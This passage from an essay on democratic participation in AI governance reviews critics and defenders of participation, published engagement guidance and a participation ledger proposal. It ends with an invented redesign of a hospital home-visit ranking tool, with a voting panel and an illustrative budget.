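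Himmelreich's other objections don't depend on that premise. He argues that participation in AI duplicates existing governance and uses resources in ways that lead to further injustices. He also calls it "morally myopic", meaning that the public has oversights too. Finally, he argues that it is the wrong kind of response to injustice. If a majority shares the prejudice that a system encodes, asking more people will confirm it. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, for example, one participant wanted to restrict access to AI for people with criminal records, whom a legal right protects better than a vote does.

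These problems with participation don't mean that AI should be left to companies. Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) argues that competitive elections give political leaders an interest in governing well, and that governing takes leadership and strategic decisions. Stakeholder panels lack this electoral incentive because they don't lose office for giving bad advice. But the same commentary draws on Robert Dahl, who treated organised groups pressing their interests as part of democracy.

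In Amsterdam and Detroit, elected councillors gave their views only late in the process, and it would have been better to ask them earlier. Objectors in both cities asked for more democratic control of officials, which is close to what Himmelreich recommends.

Other philosophers defend participation for reasons that have little to do with better decisions. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that developers can relate to people as equals only by listening to those whose lives they affect. They cite research showing that people are more satisfied with an outcome, even an unfavourable one, if they think the process was fair. In one experiment on dividing goods, explaining the algorithm did not make it seem fairer, but letting groups discuss and change its results did, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Those groups may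 have valued being heard, or may have checked the results and found nothing better.

Lin (2024), in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, points out that Himmelreich argues against one specific form of democratic governance, direct and broad participation. Maas and Moreno Inglés don't want everybody involved either, only representative groups. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks but consider eight sceptical arguments against it to be misconceptions. Himmelreich's case is therefore strong against asking everyone about everything, but much weaker against giving welfare applicants a defined role in decisions about a welfare system.

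### Blocking what other people need

The Boston hearings also show how local vetoes can exclude people who would benefit from a project. Some of the people who would have moved into the new homes lived in other towns, so they had no official of their own to lobby. Officials who complain about uninformed opponents of data centres have a similar worry, although the benefits of a data centre are easier to dispute than those of a home.

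Massachusetts deals with this by limiting the veto. Under Chapter 40B, a developer can bypass local zoning if less than 10 per cent of the town's housing is affordable and at least 20 to 25 per cent of the new homes will stay affordable for the long term. Towns that have reached 10 per cent keep their normal powers. The same approach could work for AI. Patients could be allowed to veto transcription software at their own clinic, since only they would go without it and they can judge whether they mind. They would not be able to veto a medical model shared with other clinics, because they would be deciding for those clinics' patients too.

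Participation can also harm people by causing delay. If Allegheny County's screening tool helps staff find high-risk children they would otherwise have overlooked, each month of meetings before its launch meant that more of these children were overlooked. They would have been harder to notice than the parents who came to the meetings.

But the harm from delay depends on whether the system works, which nobody knows for certain beforehand. Amsterdam would have saved 20 months if it had stopped when its Participation Council asked it to. Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* says organisations often sideline participation by claiming it would be too slow, complex or costly. Advocates wrote that, but a claim about speed is indeed easy to make and hard to check before launch.

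We have little evidence of outsiders blocking useful AI systems, mainly because they have rarely been able to block anything. The clearest candidate is the child welfare tool that a director shelved, wrongly in one manager's view, but that decision came from inside the agency. The risk of blocking useful systems is a good reason not to give a small group an unlimited veto over something that many others need. It is not a reason to oppose consultation, which cannot block anything, or to deny people a veto over what affects only them.

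### The case for refusing to take part

By contrast, other critics think participation gives people too little power to be worth their time. In *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, Gautam (2024) adapts the writer Mark Fisher's idea of "capitalist realism", the sense that no alternative to capitalism exists. AI realism is the belief that AI is inevitable and natural.

Gautam argues that most participatory projects strengthen the belief that some AI system is necessary. Organisers ask for input on the design but not on the agenda, so participants have to treat the AI system as given. They then put their effort into improving it, and the organisation can present that effort as support. Even people who co-design an AI system to criticise existing ones reinforce this belief.

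Bondre describes data scientists in Denmark who were working on job placement and set out to build algorithms that profiled individuals. The caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in how their organisation worked, which profiling jobseekers would not fix. Bondre adds that it is hard for even a well-designed participatory process to end in a decision not to build the system, because the funding and the organisers' jobs depend on building it.

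The experiment on dividing goods suggests how this could work on participants themselves. Wielinga and Buijsman treat it as evidence that having a voice matters, but a company with a bad system could treat the same result as a reason to hold a discussion and change nothing.

Taking part can also harm participants. People may lose wages. They may also have to explain their own mistreatment repeatedly to well-paid strangers, which philosophers call epistemic exploitation. Detroit's campaigners against facial recognition ended up exhausted. Speaking out can be dangerous for anyone who depends on the organisation, as the content moderator Daniel Motaung found when he lost his job at Sama.

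Gautam proposes that workshops always consider solutions without AI, question efficiency as the measure of success, and record the human labour a system needs, for instance on a card listing how many people labelled the data and under what conditions. The paper does not conclude that people should refuse, and participants who followed its proposals might still choose AI after comparing it with the alternatives. The paper is short and theoretical, and it does not test these proposals.

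Refusing works best for people who have something the organisation needs. Te Hiku Media could withhold its recordings, and nurses who refused would leave a hospital with no one to run its pilot. A single carer who declines an invitation would lose her chance to see the plans, and the organiser could easily replace her, perhaps with a proxy who is easier to please. Amsterdam's Participation Council learned enough from its meetings with the city to write its objection before it withdrew. The city still praised participation afterwards, but the council's letter is a public record that contradicts the city's description.

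People without leverage are often wiser to attend once for information and then object publicly than to attend every workshop or none. The fear of lending legitimacy to a system is mainly a reason not to participate without power, because people who can stop the system do not have to worry that their presence will be mistaken for consent. However, the demands on participants' time and the risks to their safety can increase with power. Oakland's unpaid commissioners, for example, had to review police technology in their spare time.

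### When less engagement is better

An organisation should not consult people about a decision it will not change. If a hospital has already signed the contract for an AI tool, a workshop on whether to buy it would waste carers' time. The hospital owes them a clear notice and a way to complain, and it can still ask them about whatever remains undecided, such as how a family can request an extra visit.

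Engagement should also avoid asking people for views they have already given. A city that wants to know what welfare recipients think of scoring applicants could start by reading the Participation Council's letter. If officials have read the objections and still disagree, another round of interviews will mostly take up the recipients' time. The officials need to answer the letter or take the dispute to someone with the authority to settle it.

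A vote can be worse than no vote when basic rights are at stake. Nobody should ask a town's majority whether a benefits system may treat a minority worse. People from the minority can help show how the harm happens, but their protection should not depend on persuading the other participants.

Some forms of engagement put participants at too much risk and should not be used. For example, if a hospital manager could identify night nurses who criticise an AI tool, and nobody can prevent retaliation, the hospital should not invite them to a recorded meeting. A union could pass on their concerns without names, or an outside researcher could collect them. If neither is possible, the hospital can study complaints and missed visits without asking anyone to risk retaliation.

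Small and easily reversed choices need little engagement. A hospital can ask two nurses about the layout of a screen and change it again if others dislike it. Urgent decisions may have to be made first and discussed afterwards, as when the hospital switches off a faulty tool overnight. Urgency better justifies stopping a system without consultation than starting one, because switching a tool off is easy to undo, while a rushed launch can cause harm that later consultation cannot reverse.

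## What would power-aware engagement require in practice?

Before inviting participants, an organisation that wants to share power over an AI system has to decide what will happen if they say no. Published guidance explains how to choose participants, pay them and report back to them, but it usually leaves the final decision with the organisation. A hospital could therefore follow the guidance closely and still buy a tool that every carer had opposed.

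### What the existing guidance adds

*Making AI Inclusive* (Park, 2022), a white paper for Partnership on AI, draws on nearly 70 interviews with people who work on AI, more than a third of them based outside the US, Canada, the UK and the EU. Its four principles are that all participation is labour, that engagement must address differences in power, that people can take part at every stage of development, and that inclusion belongs with other principles such as transparency. If participation is labour, participants can expect pay and can decline to take part.

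Park warns that hiring more people to talk to the public may change little if their team cannot act on what they hear. If no community member takes part in decisions, Park wants the staff who work with the community to have the authority to act in its interests. That would help the many practitioners who see themselves as advocates but have no power. But they would still work for the company, which could reassign them.

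Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025), written for companies new to public engagement, turns principles like these into questions about whether participants can veto a product, withdraw their contributions after the engagement ends, or take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. These are the right questions, but a company could answer "no" to all of them and carry on. Partnership on AI acknowledges that the company can end an engagement whenever it likes and keeps control of the data, and that fully empowering marginalised participants "may not be an option". It does advise companies to have a clear process for withdrawing from a project if participants identify direct harm to the public.

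ECNL and SocietyInside built their revised framework around a shared purpose, a trustworthy process and visible impact, after taking input from more than 300 people and groups. Its most useful advice covers what happens before and after the meetings. Organisers should state in advance what they cannot change, so that people can decide whether to come. Afterwards, organisers should explain why they rejected a suggestion and let participants respond before the final launch. The framework also includes a map of the organisation's staff, sorted by their influence and by how much they support acting on the results. Powerful sceptics may have a budget or a job at stake, and organisers should find this out before giving them an unwelcome report.

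The framework's two pilots had modest results. In Amsterdam, a citizen panel recommended lights and recognisable stickers for the bicycles that scan public spaces, and the city added them. Residents also valued knowing how much influence they had. The reported changes made the scanning easier to notice, but ECNL and SocietyInside do not describe residents having any choice about whether the city scanned its streets. At Discord, ECNL joined while staff were still developing ideas, which let it influence several product areas but meant the company had less to show people. Discord promised to use the feedback and report on the changes, but the framework does not name a specific change to a Discord product.

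All this guidance is easier to apply once an organisation has a project. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) wrote *The Situate AI Guidebook* to help public agencies decide whether to start one. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which used a fraud-detection system for more than two years before realising that the system had falsely flagged over 90 per cent of its cases. Over eight months, they worked with 32 people from four US agencies and three advocacy groups, some of which support parents who have had bad experiences with child welfare services.

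The guidebook by Kawakami and colleagues contains 132 questions about a proposed tool's goals, its social and legal effects, its data and model, and the agency's ability to govern it. Participants were drawn to questions that bring out disagreement, such as what counts as a fair decision. The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook, which the project's website describes as a work in progress. There is no evidence yet that using it leads agencies to drop more bad proposals, and the agency still makes the decision.

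### Eight requirements and how to check them

The table lists eight requirements drawn from this guidance and from the cases in which people did or did not get their way. An outsider should be able to apply the test for each one without relying on the organisation's description of itself.

| Requirement | Test | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Engage while "no" is still possible | Did the first meeting come before the organisation signed a contract or set a launch date? | Some evidence |
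| State which decisions are open | Does the invitation list the open and closed decisions and name who makes each one? | Mostly argument |
| Let participants help set the agenda | Did the meetings cover a question that the organisers had not proposed? | Mostly argument |
| Pay participants and fund their own advisers | Does the budget give an hourly rate, and did participants choose the adviser? | Mostly argument |
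| Protect people from retaliation | Can a participant complain to someone outside management who can reverse a punishment? | Evidence of the risk, but not that protections work |
| Give some group a power to block or delay | Which document grants the power, and who enforces it? | Evidence from individual cases |
| Answer each recommendation with reasons | Does a public list include every recommendation, even demands to stop, with a reply? | Evidence about satisfaction |
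| Keep a route to reopen the decision | Who can demand a review after launch, and does the system keep running meanwhile? | Some evidence |

Organisations usually hear stakeholders' objections too late. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examined 91 abandoned AI systems, using a public database of AI incidents. Organisations abandoned 77 of them only after deployment. Stakeholder feedback contributed in about half of the 91 cases, but this was frequently anger on social media, criticism from advocacy groups or investigative journalism. The database collects controversies, so it misses projects that organisations quietly dropped at the planning stage.

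Chappidi and Singh therefore also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 abandoned systems. Many were abandoned before deployment, usually for practical reasons such as weak data or lack of money. Most respondents reported no set process for deciding whether to build at all. An organisation without one can hold its first stakeholder meeting early and still have nobody whose job is to consider not building the system. The two sets of cases show that early engagement lets organisations drop a bad system when they have spent less on it, but not that it makes them more likely to do so.

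An organisation can publish terms of reference to show which decisions are open. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, includes a document that sets out a deliberation's scope, timeframe, authority and limits, along with a log of the arguments on each side. The comments from Amsterdam's residents suggest that people appreciate such clarity, but the main reason to provide it is that participants should know what they are giving their time to. The case for a shared agenda is similar. New Haven's residents and the people OpenAI surveyed could answer only the questions they were given, and nobody has measured how much a more open agenda would have changed.

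Whether people can keep attending depends on money. In *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), a workshop participant said that monthly meetings were sustainable only if the budget covered childcare and travel. This is one participant's judgement, and such payments may not make the group more typical of the people affected. Remote access did not clearly do so at council meetings in California.

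Organisations often drop AI systems for practical reasons, which strengthens the case for paying an adviser to help the people a system affects. Critics of Alpaca, a Stanford language model, objected to its misinformation, but according to Chappidi and Singh the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. A carer may know that a tool is unfair but be unable to show that its data are poor or its upkeep expensive. An adviser who answers to her can look for faults that a finance director would take seriously.

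Daniel Motaung's dismissal in Kenya showed that people who speak up risk retaliation. Partnership on AI notes that employees may hold back criticism because they fear for their jobs, and suggests policies to protect whistleblowers. The guidance does not report any test of whether such policies work. A hospital could at least check afterwards whether nurses who spoke up got worse shifts, or whether patients who complained got fewer visits.

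The evidence for giving people the power to block or delay comes from individual cases, such as the seats Philadelphia residents won and Oakland's surveillance ordinance. These cases are not a fair sample, and people with enough support to win formal power might have won concessions anyway. *Co-Producing AI* proposes community veto rights throughout a system's life, but the idea came from workshops with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, and no lay citizens took part. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the veto in a working organisation.

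Giving reasons has better support, but for a narrower benefit. Research cited by Wielinga and Buijsman links a fair process to satisfaction with the outcome. ECNL and SocietyInside say that people do not expect organisations to adopt all their views, but want to know why when they don't. Reasons are still a poor substitute for the power to delay, because an organisation can give them and change nothing.

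The decision has to stay open after launch because many faults appear only then, as the 77 late abandonments suggest. Organisations also keep suspended systems running elsewhere or bring them back. Uber suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but continued operating in Pittsburgh, and Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions for reviving a system. The people who got the system stopped should have a say in those conditions, or they may have to run the same campaign again.

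### A ledger for keeping promises

An organisation can accept a recommendation and then undo it in the next software update without anyone noticing. To prevent this, Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a participation ledger, a digital record that links people's contributions to the changes developers made and lets anyone with access check whether those changes have lasted.

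Each entry describes a contribution, such as a comment, a label or a report of harm. It also gives the contributor's role, the uses they agreed to, how long the organisation may keep the material, and the terms of payment. In a sample entry, a resident with the pseudonym P12 writes a prompt describing an accessible waterfront park. P12 agrees to its use in research and design for three years and receives 50 Canadian dollars.

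Mushkani's worked example shows how the links work. At a planning workshop, participants notice that an AI image generator leaves continuous wheelchair-accessible paths out of its pictures of a promenade. A facilitator records the prompt and the participants' explanation. Developers change the tool so that it must show ramps and continuous paths, and link this change to the entry. They also add a test with fixed prompts and a scoring guide that the participants defined. The corrected version passes, but when a later version fails, the ledger shows that the developers have broken something participants had asked them to fix.

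An authorised steward, often a community organisation, can then use a "capability voucher" to pause the image generator until the developers repair it and it passes again. This works only if the organisation using the tool has agreed to honour vouchers, in its release process or in its contract with the supplier. Mushkani offers a contract clause that puts a supplier in serious breach if it fails to deliver the ledger with each release.

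Payment can also continue, with a participant earning a "participation credit" if their test catches a fault in a later version. The organisation has to set the credit's value. The credit can go to a pseudonym or a whole group, which reduces the risk that payment records identify critics.

The ledger's format makes it hard to alter old entries secretly, but it cannot show what was never entered, so a developer could leave out the comments that were hardest to act on. Mushkani suggests having stewards co-sign changes, and limiting credits to discourage people from submitting poor tests for money.

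No public body has yet shown that any of this works in regular use. Mushkani checked that sample entries fit the format and compared the proposed standard with documents from four urban AI projects. Only one project's documents specified payment, and none fully recorded which contribution led to which change. Mushkani had worked on at least three of the four, so this is partly self-criticism. No one yet knows whether an organisation would honour a voucher when pausing was expensive.

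In the worked example, the facilitator is the steward, so an organiser who hires the facilitator would in effect be choosing who can pause its tool. The ledger suits complaints that developers can turn into a test. A demand not to build the system produces no change to retest, so it could drop out of the ledger, just as Pandey and Saxena expect it to drop out of official records.

### Redesigning the home-visit tool

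In the invented example, the hospital's executives alone decided to rank patients for home visits by their risk of emergency admission. Suppose they start again before choosing a vendor and set up a panel of three executives, three nurses, three patients and three carers. The nurses' union, a patients' group and the carers' association each choose their own representatives.

The panel needs nine of its twelve votes to set the tool's goal or its test of success. Executives and nurses have six votes, so they need at least three from patients and carers. Any six members can delay the purchase or pause the tool for up to 60 days, so patients and carers can do either without a vote from anyone who works for the hospital. If the panel is still divided after 60 days, the regional health authority that funds the visits decides. The authority writes these rules into its funding agreement so that the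 executives cannot drop them. A law could also make such rules binding, but few laws on AI would.

In the new grid, a group that "shares" a decision votes on it with the others.

| Decision | Executives | Vendor engineers | Nurses | Patients | Unpaid carers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the tool | Decides | Advises | Can delay | Can delay | Can delay |
| Its goal | Shares | Advises | Shares | Shares | Shares |
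| The data it uses | Decides | Can block | Advises | Can block new data about patients | Can block data about carers |
| The test of success | Shares | Advises | Shares | Shares | Shares |
| Deployment | Decides | Can block | Can block if the pilot fails | Can block if the pilot fails | Can block if the pilot fails |
| Stopping it | Decides | Advises | Can pause | Can pause | Can pause |

The executives still decide whether to build the tool, because they are responsible for the whole service, including patients who might benefit and aren't represented on the panel. But first they have to discuss other options, such as a telephone line for carers whose relatives are getting worse. If six panel members are still opposed, the authority hears their case before the hospital signs anything.

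Carers make the biggest difference in choosing the tool's goal. The original tool's low score for the woman with dementia may have been accurate, since her daughter's care made an emergency admission less likely. Better data or a clearer screen would not have helped, because the hospital was predicting the wrong thing. Once a carer explains this, the panel can vote to look instead for patients who need more nursing than they get, whether or not a relative is providing the rest.

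The new goal is harder to measure because the hospital has records of admissions but not of unmet need. Nurses would have to assess a sample of patients. If the engineers report that no reliable model is possible, the panel will have found a practical reason to stop before the hospital pays for the tool.

Carers may not want the hospital to record how many hours of care they provide, in case managers use the figures to justify fewer visits. The carers' three members can block that data without needing six votes, because it concerns only carers. The patients' members have the same power over new kinds of data about patients.

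The panel keeps emergency admissions as a measure of success and adds the hours that relatives work, which it tracks through an anonymous survey approved by the carers' members. The pilot passes only if admissions do not rise and carers' average hours increase by no more than one a week. An outside evaluator checks the results. If the pilot fails, any six members can block the launch until a new version passes. The executives can still reject a tool that passes.

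After launch, any patient or carer can ask the panel for a review. The panel publishes its answer, and six members can pause the tool while they investigate. During a pause, nurses plan visits as they did before the tool was launched. Because a pause could harm patients the tool would have found, it ends after 60 days unless the authority extends it.

The executives give up sole control of the tool's purpose and the criteria for judging it. They can no longer sign a contract before consulting, or overrule the panel to launch a tool that failed its pilot. The body that pays for the service also learns of their disagreements with patients. The executives still control the budget, staff and choice of vendor, and can switch the tool off at any time.

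Because the redesign adds no nurses, an extra visit to the woman with dementia may mean one fewer for a patient who lives alone, and three patients cannot represent everyone who might lose visits. But people on both sides of that choice would at least vote on the rule that determines it.

### What it might cost

This illustrative one-year budget uses invented rates. The panel holds twelve three-hour meetings, and each member spends two hours preparing for each meeting. An interviewer also visits 40 patients and carers who cannot attend.

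| Item | Quantity | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for three patients and three carers | 360 hours | $40 | $14,400 |
| Replacement care during meetings and travel | 144 hours | $30 | $4,320 |
| Travel for patients and carers | 72 return trips | $20 | $1,440 |
| Cover for three nurses | 180 hours | $50 | $9,000 |
| Adviser chosen by the patients and carers | 80 hours | $150 | $12,000 |
| Independent facilitator | 96 hours | $100 | $9,600 |
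| Pay for 40 people interviewed at home | 40 hours | $40 | $1,600 |
| Interviewer | 80 hours | $60 | $4,800 |
| Outside evaluator for the pilot | 100 hours | $120 | $12,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$69,160** |

The total leaves out the executives' time. At the rate in the table, the same money would pay for about 1,380 hours of nursing, so the panel takes funds that could go to patient care. This may be reasonable for a tool that would redirect thousands of visits a year. For a small trial on one ward, the hospital could hold three meetings instead of twelve, or hire another nurse for a few months.

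Less than a quarter of the money goes to paying patients and carers. Without an adviser, the panel would depend on the vendor's engineers to explain their own product, yet the adviser will look easy to cut if the hospital has to save money.

### If the organisation will not share power

Many organisations will read a grid like this and decline. They can still pay people, protect them, set clear limits and give reasons, none of which requires sharing a decision. They should also say plainly what they are keeping for themselves. An honest invitation from the hospital might read:

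> We have decided to buy a tool that ranks patients for home visits. This consultation cannot change that decision, the tool's goal or how we judge its success. We want your advice on how to tell families about the tool and how they can ask for an extra visit. The director of nursing will decide by 1 June and publish her reasons. If you think we should not use the tool, you can write to the regional health authority, which funds the visits.

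After sending this letter, the hospital should not describe the tool as co-designed or treat attendance as approval. Partnership on AI warns that participants may feel pressure to support whatever a company proposes, so the hospital should interpret even their praise cautiously. Some carers would probably stay away after reading the letter. Others might come for the information, or use the afternoon to write to the health authority.
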